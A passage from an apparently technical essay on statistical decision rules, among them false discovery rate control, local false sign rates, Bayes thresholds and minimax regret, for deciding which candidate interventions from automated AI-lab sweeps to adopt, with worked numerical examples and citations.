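Running Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% is thus close to the right choice for a lab with a cost ratio of 3. It is a poor choice for a lab with a cost ratio of 9, because 10% is that lab's break-even rate. At an FDR of exactly 10%, the lab makes nine true adoptions for each false one. It gains 9 from the true adoptions and loses 9 from the false one, so it would have done as well by adopting nothing and skipping the sweep.

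As the lab moves down the list from the strongest candidate, each adoption adds to its expected gain until the local rate reaches 10%. After that, each further adoption slightly reduces the gain. Benjamini-Hochberg at the break-even level continues adopting until these losses cancel the gains from the strong candidates. In the sweep of 150, a small gain remains, equivalent to 0.8 of a working intervention, because the true FDR is 9% rather than 10%. Stopping at 0.0013 would have produced a gain of 2.9.

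Defenders of the FDR can reply that nobody should run the procedure at the break-even level, and Soloff and colleagues agree. But how much lower the target should be depends on the size of the effects. With a cost ratio of 9, the best batch has an FDR of 4% if working candidates have effects of 2.49 standard errors, 1% if the effects are 4 standard errors, and nearly 7% if they are 1.5. Because a lab doesn't know the effects beforehand, it can't use its cost ratio to set a target FDR, though it can use it to set a cutoff for the local rate.

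### The support line procedure

Soloff and colleagues devised a procedure that applies this cutoff without needing π₀ or f₁. The lab sorts its p-values, sets a level ℓ, normally 1/(1 + ω), and compares the k-th smallest p-value with the line kℓ/m. It finds the k at which the p-value is furthest below the line, and adopts the k candidates with the smallest p-values. If no p-value is below the line, it adopts nothing. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the lab would instead adopt every candidate up to the last p-value below a sloping line.

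For the five p-values above, with the level at 0.05, the gaps are 0, 0.008, 0.005, −0.005 and −0.195. The second is the largest, so the lab adopts two candidates, compared with three under Benjamini-Hochberg. In practice, a lab would use a higher level than for the FDR, because the level now limits the risk from the weakest adoption rather than the average risk across adoptions.

The rule measures how crowded the p-values are. Each further candidate raises the line by ℓ/m, so including it is worthwhile only if its p-value exceeds the previous one by less than that. If all the candidates were null, neighbouring p-values would be about 1/m apart. With ℓ at 25%, the lab in effect continues while p-values are at least four times as dense as they would be by chance alone, which means that at most about a quarter of those near the threshold are null. In the sweep of 150, the threshold is roughly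 0.004 and the rule yields between six and seven true adoptions.

Soloff and colleagues prove that, with independent tests and evenly spread null p-values, the last adoption is false with probability exactly π₀ℓ. In their proof, they fix every p-value except one null candidate's, which they vary from 0 to 1. They show that the values that would make this candidate the last adoption have a total length of ℓ/m. Each null candidate therefore has a probability of ℓ/m of being the last adoption, and summing over the m₀ null candidates gives π₀ℓ.

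The procedure depends more on independence than Benjamini-Hochberg does. When the researchers gave every pair of tests the same positive correlation, the last discovery was false more often than the procedure is meant to allow, and the excess grew with the correlation. Comparing every candidate with the same measurement of the incumbent produces this pattern of correlation, so a lab would benefit from measuring the incumbent on many more runs than any candidate. Versions of the procedure that estimate π₀ from the data gain power, but Mostow and Xiang found that a standard estimate fails under strong positive correlation and recommend a more cautious setting. Zhang and colleagues' method, Domino, limits the chance of a false last discovery under any dependence between tests, and can also limit the chance that the last k discoveries are all false.

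The procedure also assumes that smaller p-values are always better evidence. If some working candidates tend to produce middling p-values, the least promising adoption may be in the middle of the batch, where this guarantee doesn't apply.

### A local rate without a prior

Some statisticians object to the local rate because it treats whether an intervention works as random, when the answer is fixed and a lab may have no defensible prior for it. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (Xiang, Soloff and Fithian, 2025) defines the rate without a prior. At any value of the test statistic, the rate is the sum of the null candidates' probability densities divided by the sum for all candidates.

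The 25% in the example can be read as a frequency over repeated sweeps. The same 135 candidates are null and the same 15 work in every sweep, but which candidate lands near p = 0.005 is random. If the lab repeated the sweep many times and collected every candidate that landed there, about a quarter of them would be null. Xiang and colleagues prove that the cutoff 1/(1 + ω) remains the best rule among those that judge each candidate by its own result alone.

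They also show how far off a lab can be if it uses the FDR to judge individual candidates. Software often reports each test's q-value, the lowest FDR target at which the test would pass. In a simulation of 3,000 tests with 150 real effects, about half of the hypotheses with a q-value of 25% were null. In another example, a result with a q-value of about 6% had a local rate close to 20%.

The drawback of the local rate is that the lab has to estimate it, and the estimate improves slowly. With the support line procedure, halving the error in the local rate at the threshold takes about eight times as many candidates. In an example by Soloff and colleagues with 1,000 tests and a target of 20%, the true rate at the threshold can reach 24% in one case in twenty. A sweep of 150 candidates would give a less precise estimate.

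The rate also describes a candidate only as a member of the group it was tested with. If a lab has good reason to expect more from data-filtering methods than from changes to the system prompt, a single rate for both will be too high for the first and too low for the second. Xiang and colleagues suggest using a smaller group of similar hypotheses then. Doing so brings back the question of what counts as a family and leaves fewer candidates for estimating the rate.

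## The case for controlling errors of sign

In the sweep of 150, a null candidate has an effect of exactly zero, which few real interventions can have. If a lab retrains a model on different data, the new model will answer some questions differently, and its average score over unlimited questions will almost certainly be a little higher or lower than before. Tukey argued in *The Philosophy of Multiple Comparisons* (1991) that the effects of any two treatments differ "in some decimal place", so it is foolish to ask whether they differ. He preferred to ask whether the evidence is strong enough to tell which way they differ, and Stephens takes up that question.

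On this view, the mistake to worry about is adopting a change that makes the model worse. If a change meant to reduce deception increases it instead, users are worse off while the lab believes it has dealt with the problem. The one-sided tests used so far count both harmful and ineffective candidates as null, so they don't distinguish between them.

### Three ways to measure sign errors

Gelman and Tuerlinckx (2000), in *Type S error rates*, let a researcher claim that an effect is positive, claim that it is negative, or make no claim. A type S error (S for sign) is a claim in the wrong direction. For a lab, adopting a candidate amounts to claiming that its true effect θ is positive, so a type S error is adopting a candidate whose θ is negative. Three quantities build on this idea:

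- type S error rate = P(θ has the opposite sign to the one claimed, given that a claim was made)
- false sign rate = E[(number of claims with the wrong sign)/max(R, 1)], where R is the number of claims
- local false sign rate = the smaller of P(θ ≤ 0 | data) and P(θ ≥ 0 | data)

The false sign rate is the counterpart of the FDR, and Leung and Tran (2022), in *Adaptive procedures for directional false discovery rate control*, call it the directional FDR. *Directional FDR Control for Sub-Gaussian Sparse GLMs* (2021) defines the counterpart of the FWER as the probability of getting at least one sign wrong.

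Stephens introduced the local false sign rate. When a lab adopts a candidate because it is probably an improvement, this rate is P(θ ≤ 0 | data), the probability given the data that the candidate's true effect θ is zero or negative. The average of this rate over the adopted candidates estimates the false sign rate of the batch.

Authors disagree about how to treat effects of exactly zero. Leung and Tran count any claim about the sign of such an effect as an error, since zero is neither positive nor negative. *Adaptive Sign Error Control* (Yu and Hoff, 2018) assumes that no effect is exactly zero. The choice can change the local false sign rate by a factor of two. In the sweep of 150, a candidate with a p-value near 0.005 has a 25% probability of being null, so its local false sign rate is also 25% if a zero counts as an error. If the 135 null candidates instead had tiny effects, half positive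 and half negative, the lab would see the same results, but the rate would be about 12.5%.

If zeros count as errors, the local false sign rate is never below the local false discovery rate for an exact zero. Both θ ≤ 0 and θ ≥ 0 include the case θ = 0, so each is at least as probable as θ = 0 alone. In an example from Stephens, an effect is negative with probability 95%, zero with probability 3% and positive with probability 2%. The local false discovery rate is 3%. The local false sign rate is 5%, because the best guess is that the effect is negative, and that guess is wrong if the effect is zero (3%) or positive (2%).

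### A six-point gain

Suppose the true effects of the interventions agents propose are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 point. Half help, half do harm, and few change the score by more than 2 points. The benchmark is small, so each measured effect has a standard error of 3 points. One candidate shows a gain of 6 points, which is two standard errors above zero (one-sided p = 0.023).

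With a normal prior and normal errors, the distribution of the true effect given the result is also normal. If the prior has standard deviation τ and the standard error is s, then

expected true effect = estimate × τ²/(τ² + s²) = 6 × 1/(1 + 9) = 0.6 points,

standard deviation = √(τ²s²/(τ² + s²)) = √0.9 = 0.95 points.

The expected effect is 0.63 standard deviations above zero, so the candidate has a 26% chance of doing harm. The p-value is much smaller because it is calculated without considering how rare large true effects are. Most of the measured gain is probably noise, because a true gain of 6 points would be six standard deviations from the average intervention, while noise of two standard errors is fairly common.

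A measured gain of 2 points with a standard error of 1 has the same p-value, but the expected true gain is 1 point and the chance of harm is 8%. This smaller measured gain is therefore a better reason to adopt the intervention than the larger one.

If a lab tested 150 candidates of this kind with a standard error of 3 points and adopted those with a p-value of 0.05 or less, it would adopt about nine. Their average measured gain would be 6.3 points, but their average true gain would be 0.6. Two or three of them would make the model worse. A candidate would have to show a measured gain of nearly 16 points for its chance of making the model worse to be as low as 5%.

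*Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (Gelman, 2016) simulated a million comparisons from the same model, with true effects typically half the size of the noise. About 7% of the ordinary 95% intervals excluded zero, and 14% of those had the wrong sign. Intervals that used the correct prior excluded zero only 62 times in a million, because data this noisy seldom show the direction of an effect.

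### Weak effects and the false discovery rate

Weinstein, Su and colleagues (2020), in *A Power Analysis for Model-X Knockoffs with ℓp-Regularized Statistics*, warn that a procedure can control the FDR and still have a very high false sign rate when effects are weak. This happens when only exact zeros count as null. If no effect is exactly zero, the FDR is zero whatever anyone adopts, as Yu and Hoff note. In the sweep just described, a lab that adopted every candidate with a positive estimate would adopt about 75. Its FDR would be zero, but about 30 of those candidates would make the model worse.

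The one-sided version of Benjamini-Hochberg avoids this because it counts harmful candidates as null. *Response-guided knockoffs for prespecified directional FDR control in linear models* (2026) uses the same definition when the direction of the claim is fixed in advance, as it is for a lab that adopts only improvements. A lab using Benjamini-Hochberg at a 10% target would adopt something in only about one in six of these weak sweeps. When it did, the adopted candidate would have about a 14% chance of being harmful. The false sign rate would still be only 2 or 3%, because it is averaged over all the sweeps, including those with no adoptions. A lab that has just adopted a candidate should therefore look at that candidate's local rate.

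A common criticism is based on this overlap. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, argues that a sign error rate is the same as either the type 1 error rate of a directional test or the FDR, because it only removes the single value zero from the possible effects. Replication Index's *Gelman’s Type-S Error* (2026) adds that researchers have long used ordinary significance tests to learn the direction of an effect.

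Lakens is right about the FDR if harmful candidates count as null. But the type 1 error rate is not the chance that a candidate that passes the test is harmful. In the six-point example, about a quarter of the candidates that pass a 5% test are harmful. In a reply to Lakens, Gelman explains that he and his colleagues developed the idea of sign errors mainly to show what happens when people select results for statistical significance. A lab selects results in this way when it adopts whatever passes a threshold.

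### Controlling sign errors without a prior

When a researcher may claim an effect in either direction, the standard method is a directional version of Benjamini-Hochberg, which Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed in 2005. The researcher runs the usual procedure on two-sided p-values and gives each discovery the sign of its estimate. If the tests are independent, the false sign rate stays at or below the target, even when giving a sign to an effect that is truly zero counts as an error.

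Yu and Hoff observed that running Benjamini-Hochberg at the target error rate is stricter than necessary if no effect is exactly zero, because a significant estimate of a minuscule effect has the right sign about half the time. Their "loose control" procedure therefore allows a threshold twice as high for the same number of discoveries, which amounts to running Benjamini-Hochberg at double the target.

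For a lab that adopts only gains, the doubling works only if tiny effects are not mostly harmful. Suppose again that the 135 null candidates in the sweep of 150 have tiny effects, and that the lab wants at most 10% of its adoptions to be harmful. Doubling the target to 20% raises the p-value threshold from 0.005 to about 0.015. The lab then adopts about nine working candidates instead of seven, plus two with tiny effects. About 9% of the adoptions are harmful if as many of the tiny effects help as harm, but the share rises to 18% if nearly all of them are slightly harmful.

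Another approach is to repeat the experiments. Loper and Regier (2024), in *Model-Free Error Assessment for Breadth-First Studies*, assume only that a repeat gets each sign right at least half the time. Whenever the first result has the wrong sign, the repeat then has at least an even chance of disagreeing with it. The expected share of disagreements is therefore at least half the share of errors, so

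share of wrong signs ≤ 2 × expected share of disagreements.

Suppose a lab adopts 19 candidates, then retrains each one and scores it on fresh questions. If two gains turn into losses, the estimated upper limit is four wrong signs among the 19, though this is rough with so few candidates. The lab must also measure the incumbent again, so that the original and repeat results don't share an error. The limit can be far too high, because a tiny real gain will often change sign in a repeat.

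Loper and Regier applied the method to experiments that expose cells to many drugs or gene edits and record which genes become more or less active. Like an automated sweep, these experiments measure many effects with only two or three repeats each. They found that existing methods, including Benjamini-Hochberg, exceeded their stated error rates in some cases and were needlessly strict in others. Their method could sometimes yield more discoveries at the same target error rate.

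### The size of an effect

A sign error rate counts a gain of a hundredth of a point as a success. Lakens and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026) that if nobody cares about an effect of exactly zero, a researcher should instead choose the smallest effect worth having and test whether the true effect exceeds it. A lab can do this by setting the margin of its one-sided null above zero. Weinstein and colleagues consider it a disadvantage that the results then depend on the margin, whereas everyone can agree on where zero is. This seems a minor drawback for adoption decisions, since a lab has to decide anyway what gain would justify a change.

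A margin can also be used with the Bayesian calculation. In the six-point example, there is a 34% chance that the true gain is at least 1 point. The lab can report this beside the 26% chance of harm, because the two figures together describe the candidate better than either alone.

The sign error rate also counts a tiny harm the same as a large one. If the six-point candidate does harm, the average loss is about 0.6 points, and the chance of losing more than 1 point is 5%. Another candidate might have a 10% chance of harm, but any harm would be severe. The second candidate has the lower local false sign rate, though many labs would rather risk the first. Adding a second margin below zero would help, but a full answer needs a loss function that grows with the size of the effect. The rate does not cover harm on other measures, which guardrails are meant to catch.

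### Where the prior comes from

The 26% chance of harm depends on the assumed prior. If true effects had a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 1, the same result would imply an 8% chance. If every effect size were equally likely beforehand, the chance would equal the p-value, 2.3%. If the average intervention lowered the score by 1 point and the standard deviation were still 1 point, the chance would be 62%.

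Gelman replies that some prior information is usually available, and that with many comparisons an analyst can estimate the spread of true effects from the results themselves. That estimate is less reliable for a small, noisy sweep. In the six-point example, the estimates have a variance of 10, of which 9 comes from noise and 1 from true differences. With 150 candidates, the measured variance typically misses its true value by more than 1 by chance, so the lab could hardly tell this sweep from one in which nothing had any effect. If the noise comes from the questions, using nine times as many would cut the standard error to 1 point. The variance would then be 2, compared with 1 if nothing worked, and 150 candidates would be enough to see the difference.

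Stephens's adaptive shrinkage method estimates the prior from the whole set of results. It assumes that the distribution of true effects has a single peak at zero, so larger effects are rarer. In its simplest form, the prior is a mixture of a spike at exactly zero and many normal distributions centred on zero, with widths from very small to very large. The software finds the mixture that best fits the estimates and their standard errors, with a penalty that favours a large spike to avoid understating the error rates. It then calculates the distribution of each candidate's true effect, as in the six-point example, and uses it to calculate the local false sign rate.

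Stephens argues that data can support estimates of the local false sign rate better than estimates of the local false discovery rate. No experiment can distinguish an effect of exactly zero from a minuscule one, so the share of exact zeros is always uncertain. If a candidate's estimated effect is exactly zero, its local false discovery rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on that share. With a symmetric prior, its local false sign rate is at least 50% whatever the share, which correctly indicates that the result gives no information about direction. *Empirical Bayes Shrinkage of Functional Effects* (2026), which presents a method for studying how genetic effects change over time, also describes sign rates as generally more robust.

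The assumption of a single peak fails in the sweep of 150, where 15 candidates sit together at 2.49 standard errors. Agents that submitted many variants of one good idea would produce a similar cluster. Stephens regards strongly two-peaked distributions as unlikely in most applications and found that they did only modest damage to the sign rates. Leung and Tran's simulations are less reassuring. They simulated 1,000 effects, often clustered away from zero, and adaptive shrinkage far exceeded the 10% target in some settings where a fifth or a half of the effects were zero.

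Leung and Tran prove that, if the prior were known, the best policy would be to make claims in order of local false sign rate, starting with the lowest. Their ZDIRECT procedure imitates this policy, but its guarantee doesn't depend on the estimated prior. At first the algorithm has only two possible results for each candidate, one strong and one weak, and no information about which occurred. It uses a single-peaked prior like Stephens's to find the candidate most likely to have the wrong sign, removes it, and repeats. A candidate with almost no effect is about equally likely to have produced the strong or the weak result, so the number of weak results still in the set estimates the number of errors among the strong ones. The algorithm stops when that number plus one, divided by the number of strong results, is at or below the target.

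If the tests are independent, the guarantee holds even when the prior is wrong, and a bad prior only reduces the number of discoveries. ZDIRECT stayed within its target in all the simulations, but when few effects were zero, it found considerably fewer correct signs than a method given the true prior.

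## The case for minimising expected loss

The candidate with a measured gain of 6 points has a 26% chance of making the model worse, and few labs would knowingly accept an error rate that high. But its expected effect is a gain of 0.6 points, so a lab would do better on average by adopting it if adoption required no resources. The right choice depends on the size of the possible gains and harms and on the resources adoption requires, which an error rate doesn't measure.

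Between 1939 and 1950, Abraham Wald developed a theory in which the decision-maker judges each rule by its expected loss. The economist Charles Manski has argued for two decades that medicine should use this theory instead of hypothesis tests. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, restates three complaints that he first made with Aleksey Tetenov. First, trials conventionally allow a 5% chance of adopting a treatment that is no better and a 10 to 20% chance of missing one that is better, and the theory of testing does not justify the difference. Second, tests do not account for how much patients lose when an error occurs. Third, the standard theory compares two treatments, but clinicians often choose among several.

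The second complaint applies equally to the criteria in the last three sections. For example, a lab that holds its FDR at 10% treats a candidate that adds half a point the same as one that adds nine points.

### From a loss to a p-value

In an A/B test, a company shows a new version of its product to some users and the old version to others. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (Goldberg and Johndrow, 2017) uses a simple loss in which the company gains a change's true effect, Δ, if it ships the change and nothing if it doesn't. The Bayes rule is to ship when the expected gain, given the data, is positive.

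A lab also pays something to adopt a change, such as engineering time, extra training compute, or a recipe that is harder to understand. Let c be that cost in benchmark points, so that a true gain of c is just worth having. Suppose true effects are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and a candidate's estimate x has standard error s. Then

expected true effect = (τ²x + s²μ)/(τ² + s²),

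and this exceeds c when

x > c + (c − μ)s²/τ².

With a prior mean of zero and no loss from adoption itself, the right-hand side is zero, so the lab should adopt every candidate with a positive estimate. This is equivalent to a one-sided p-value threshold of 0.5. In the noisy sweep, where τ is 1 point and s is 3, an adoption loss equivalent to half a point raises the required estimate to 0.5 + 0.5 × 9 = 5 points. That is 1.67 standard errors above zero, or a p-value threshold of about 0.048. The table gives other cases, all with a prior mean of zero.

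| Standard deviation of true effects | Standard error | Adoption cost | Smallest gain worth adopting | p-value threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.37 |

The conventional 5% threshold can therefore be almost exactly right, but only by coincidence. Doubling the expected benefit needed to justify adoption from half a point to one point makes the threshold about a hundred times stricter. More precise measurement can also make it stricter. When the benefit needed is half a point, the threshold is 0.16 if the standard error is 1 point and 0.017 if it is a quarter of a point, because a very precise estimate can show that an effect is above zero but still too small to justify adoption.

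If the drawbacks of adoption equal half a point, the six-point candidate passes with an expected net gain of 0.1 points. The candidate with a gain of 2 points and a standard error of 1 has the same p-value but an expected net gain of 0.5 points, so it is worth five times as much to the lab.

In the main sweep of 150, 135 candidates do nothing and 15 add nearly 9 points each. If adopting a change carries no penalty, the lab minimises expected loss by adopting all 150, since the null candidates do no harm. If each adoption carries a penalty of half a point, the p-value threshold is about 0.16, and the lab adopts 14 working candidates and 21 null ones, so 60% of the batch is false. Because every candidate either does nothing or adds nearly 9 points, the Bayes rule is the local false discovery rate cutoff already described, and the cost ratio of 3 that matched a 10% FDR target corresponds to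 an adoption penalty of about 6.6 points. A lab that runs Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% is therefore acting as if each adoption lost three quarters of what a working intervention gains.

### What a strict threshold gives up

The noisy sweep shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The next table gives expected totals for its 150 candidates, assuming that gains from different interventions are additive.

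| Rule | Adoptions | Total true gain (points) | Net gain at a cost of 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt every positive estimate | 75 | 18.9 | −18.6 |
| p ≤ 0.05 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

If adoption carries no penalty, the 5% threshold gives up 70% of the available gain and Bonferroni gives up nearly all of it. If each adoption carries a penalty of half a point, the 5% threshold is close to the best possible and the lenient rule performs very badly. The lab also needs accurate standard errors. If it thought its standard error was 1.5 points when it was really 3, a mistake of the size Messing found, it would adopt about 46 candidates and end up 6 points worse off after penalties.

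Technology companies have the data to run this calculation on real experiments. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) estimated the distribution of true effects in three groups of A/B tests at Netflix. The mean effect in each group was close to zero. For a test on 5 million users in one of these groups, the best p-value threshold was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In a simulation with similar numbers, shipping only at p < 0.05 lost, in the worst case, nearly 80% of the returns. Goldberg and Johndrow had found a similar result with eBay's tests from 2016, where the best threshold for a typical experiment was 0.45.

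Sudijono and colleagues also prove that, for any prior and any utility that increases with the effect, some p-value threshold gives the same decisions as the Bayes rule. A lab can therefore keep software that reports p-values and change only the threshold, as long as it recalculates the threshold when the standard error changes.

They then worked backwards to find what would make 0.05 correct for Netflix. One answer was an adoption cost of about nine times the size of the average effect, which they roughly equate to a year's work for several engineers or data scientists. They consider that realistic for only some ideas. The other was a utility function in which losses count about 60 times as much as gains.

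A looser threshold lets in more false positives. Most of these have small effects, and Sudijono and colleagues are more worried that people will build new ideas on them. They suggest shipping changes according to expected returns, but investing in follow-up ideas only when the evidence meets a stricter threshold. The same division would suit a lab that wants to keep a recipe change that uses few resources without treating it as an established finding.

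These results rely on a model of how effects are distributed. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, avoid that by using past experiments to estimate how much a company would have gained if it had decided them all by a given rule. Adding up the winners' measured gains would overstate the total because of the winner's curse, so they split each experiment's users into groups, apply the rule to the data from all but one group, measure the chosen version on the group left out, and repeat until each group has been left out once.

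A study of 123 Netflix tests compared three decision rules, each using a different short-term measure as a proxy for the company's long-term goal. The best new rule raised estimated returns by about 33%, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09. Netflix adopted it because the possible gain was large and the change cost little, even though a 5% significance threshold would have ruled it out. Cross-validation showed that the two new rules performed about equally, whereas the naive totals had exaggerated the gap between them.

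An AI lab could replay its past sweeps in the same way and compare thresholds directly. It would need at least two training runs per candidate, because if it split only the questions, a run that happened to turn out well would raise the score in both halves, and some of the winner's curse would remain.

### Why the number of candidates drops out

Under the Bonferroni method, a candidate that passes in a sweep of 150 can fail in a sweep of 1,601. The Bayes threshold is the same for both. Suppose the prior is known, the errors are independent, and the lab's total gain is the sum of what each adoption brings. Then

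expected total gain = sum over adopted candidates of (expected true effect given its own estimate − c).

The lab maximises this sum by including every positive term and leaving out every negative one. No term depends on the number of candidates or on any other candidate's result, so the bar would still be 5 points in a noisy sweep of 1,500 candidates. The lab would adopt ten times as many harmful changes as in a sweep of 150, but its net gain would also be ten times as large. This formalises Viviano and colleagues' point about the doctor with a thousand patients.

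In the Bayes rule, the prior protects against lucky results by shrinking an estimate of 6 points to 0.6, however many interventions are tested. The Bonferroni correction leaves the estimate at 6 points and raises the score required for adoption as more interventions are tested.

Each of the assumptions can fail:

- If the lab estimates the prior from the sweep, more candidates give it a better estimate. The thresholds may then move in either direction.
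- Agents may run out of good ideas. Sudijono and colleagues note that average quality may fall as a company tests many more ideas, and a lower prior mean raises the bar.
- If all the candidates share one measurement of the incumbent, their results are informative about each other. When nearly all 150 estimates are well above zero, the incumbent's score was probably too low, and the lab should lower every estimate.
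- If one false adoption ruins a joint claim, or two interventions fix the same problem, the losses no longer add up and the lab can't judge candidates one at a time.

The rule also needs all the data on each candidate. If an agent submits the same model five times, a lab that enters only the best score into the formula will overstate the gain. Using the average of all five scores avoids this. Goldberg and Johndrow suspect that companies keep the 0.05 significance threshold partly as a rough defence against teams that test variants until one passes.

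### Regret without a prior

A lab with a new kind of intervention may have no past results from which to estimate a prior. Decision theorists then often use regret, which is the gain from the best available choice minus the gain from the choice made. The minimax regret rule has the smallest worst-case expected regret across all possible true effects. Leonard Savage proposed the criterion in 1951, and Manski applied it to treatment choice in 2004.

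When there are two options, expected regret is the probability of choosing the worse one multiplied by how much worse it is. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) reports a comparison by Manski and Tetenov for a trial with 145 patients in each arm and a yes-or-no outcome. The worst-case regret is 1 percentage point of success if doctors choose whichever treatment did better in the trial, and 5 points if they adopt the new treatment only when the result is significant at the 5% level. The 5-point regret occurs when the new treatment is better by about 8 points, because the test then fails to detect the improvement about 60% of the time.

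The same calculation works for any roughly normal estimate. Suppose a lab adopts a candidate if its estimate is more than T standard errors above zero, and the true effect is h standard errors in size. With Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z,

expected regret if the effect is a gain = h × Φ(T − h),

expected regret if the effect is a harm = h × Φ(−T − h).

When T is zero, both expressions have the same maximum, 0.17 standard errors. With a standard error of 3 points, the lab's average loss is at most about half a point in either direction. No other rule has a lower worst case, so the minimax rule is to adopt every candidate with a positive estimate. Sudijono and colleagues show that this remains true for a set of candidates when the total loss is the sum of the individual losses.

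A 5% test has a T of 1.645. Its maximum expected loss is 0.008 standard errors (0.025 points) from harmful adoptions and 0.84 standard errors (2.5 points) from missed improvements, about 102 times as much.

Tetenov's *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (2012) shows how to convert any test's significance level into a weight K, which is how much worse wrongful adoption is than wrongful rejection. The decision-maker multiplies regret from wrongful adoption by K, then chooses the threshold T at which the largest possible weighted regret from wrongful adoption equals the largest possible regret from wrongful rejection. Opocher's *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) gives weights of about 102 for a 5% test and 970 for a 1% test. By the same formula, Bonferroni's threshold for 150 candidates implies a weight of about 60,000. A lab that considers wrongful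 adoption ten times as bad as wrongful rejection should adopt at p-values up to about 0.20.

Minimax regret also applies when the benchmark is an imperfect proxy. Opocher describes a result by Jörg Stoye for cases where the effect in use may differ from the measured effect by up to some bound. With a standard error of 3 points, the lab should still adopt on any positive estimate if the bound is below about 3.8 points. Above that, the minimax rule is partly random. If the bound is 10 points, for example, a candidate with a measured gain of 6 points should have about a 79% chance of adoption. Opocher doubts that any policymaker would decide by lottery, and a lab presumably wouldn't either. The calculation still shows that adding questions to the benchmark stops helping once the proxy is the main source of doubt.

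The criterion gives odd results in some experiments. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) applies an exact minimax regret rule to subgroups of a real experiment and finds 18 in which the rule withholds a treatment that a 5% or 10% test would provide. In one subgroup, 35% of the 26 people with the treatment succeeded, compared with 11% of the 9 without it. The rule scores each group by subtracting half the number of people from the number of successes, which gives −4 with the treatment and −3.5 without. It withholds the treatment because the treated group, which is larger, has the lower score. In other cases the rule provides a treatment whose estimated effect is negative. The rule is optimal as a plan made before anyone sees the data, but someone who has seen the data could reasonably want to abandon it. A lab can avoid most of these problems by scoring both models on the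 same number of questions, since the rule then picks the model with the higher score.

### Whether safety justifies the weight

Keeping the incumbent can harm users as much as adopting a bad change. If the incumbent deceives users in 10% of conversations and the lab rejects a change that would have cut that to 5%, the extra deception is as bad for users as if the lab had adopted a change that raised the rate from 5% to 10%. When both errors affect the same outcome and the lab can reverse either, a weight far from 1 is hard to defend, even though weights of 102 or 970 may seem natural in safety work, where people usually put avoiding harm first.

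Rare catastrophes do not explain a weight of 102 either. Under a 5% test, the expected loss from harmful adoption is greatest when the true effect is about −0.4 standard errors, which is a loss of 1.2 points in the noisy sweep. Using this weight therefore means treating small harms as a hundred times as bad as missed gains of similar size. A lab that fears disaster needs a loss that rises steeply for large harms, rather than one that multiplies every harm by the same number.

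There are better reasons for a moderate weight. An adopted change may have side effects that the benchmark doesn't cover. A lab that believes it has fixed a problem may also stop looking for a better fix.

A moderate weight on harm implies a much stricter threshold when estimates are noisy. Suppose adoption is free, the prior mean is zero, and each point of harm counts as several points of gain. In the noisy sweep, a 5% threshold minimises expected loss for a lab that weights harms 3.7 times as heavily as gains. For a lab that weights them ten times as heavily, the threshold is 0.2%. If the estimates were very precise compared with the spread of true effects, a 5% threshold would need a weight of about 80. That explains why the figure for Netflix, which tests on millions of users, is as high as 60. A safety team with a small benchmark and weak interventions can therefore justify a 5% threshold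 with ordinary caution, though not if its benchmark is large and precise.

### When to test again first

So far, a candidate that fails the threshold is rejected, but a lab can usually also choose to run more tests. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, add this option to minimax regret. After a first study, the decision-maker adopts, rejects, or pays a fixed cost for a second study and then decides on all the data. Under the best rule, the decision-maker adopts if the estimate is far enough above zero, rejects if it is equally far below, and otherwise runs the second study. The range of estimates that leads to a second study widens as that study gets cheaper.

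This justifies strict thresholds better than error rates do. The usual two-sided 5% cutoff of 1.96 standard errors is right if running an equally precise second study adds a loss of about 0.15% of a standard error. In the noisy sweep that is 0.0045 points, so the added loss has to be nearly zero compared with what is at stake. It may be for a lab whose agents can rerun an evaluation overnight. The cutoff then separates candidates that the lab can adopt at once from those it should retest. It doesn't justify discarding a candidate with an estimate of 1.5 standard errors, as most labs would.

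Epanomeritakis and Viviano recommend reporting an A-value, the highest cost at which a second study would still be worthwhile. When two results have the same p-value, the A-value is proportional to the standard error. The six-point candidate therefore has three times the A-value of the two-point candidate, since a mistake about it could be three times as large. A funder with a limited budget should pay for the follow-ups with the highest A-value per dollar. In 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, the median A-value was about $3,500 for a $10 million rollout, but a few programmes had much higher values, which raised the mean to $310,000. If a second study cost $500,000, it would be worthwhile for three of the 42.

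A lab that has a prior can calculate the value of a retest. If adoption has drawbacks equivalent to half a point, adopting the six-point candidate now has an expected net gain of 0.1 points. Repeating the same benchmark first would add 0.07 points, because the lab could still reject the candidate if the second result were poor. A retest with nine times as many questions would add 0.21, assuming the noise comes from the questions. For the two-point candidate, an equally precise repeat would add only 0.02, since the lab would probably adopt it anyway.

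### Who chooses the prior and the loss

One objection is that people can disagree about all these inputs, and someone who wants a particular result can choose inputs that produce it. Suppose a team's candidate has a measured gain of 3 points in the noisy sweep, where the bar is 5. If the team argues that true effects have a standard deviation of 1.4 points instead of 1, the bar falls to 2.8 and its candidate passes. The data can't rule out the team's figure, because a sweep this noisy gives little evidence of whether any candidate worked.

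Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion "conflating science and advocacy". He also warns that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, which counts against a precise prior as much as against any other convenient assumption.

Error rates face the same objection. Philosophers of science since Richard Rudner in the 1950s have pointed out that accepting a hypothesis involves a judgement about how bad it would be to be wrong. A lab that uses a 5% test has made that judgement without stating it, and probably doesn't know that the implied weight may be 4, 60 or 102. A team with a stake in the result can influence it as much by choosing the family of tests as by choosing the prior. When the loss is explicit, critics can at least see which number to dispute.

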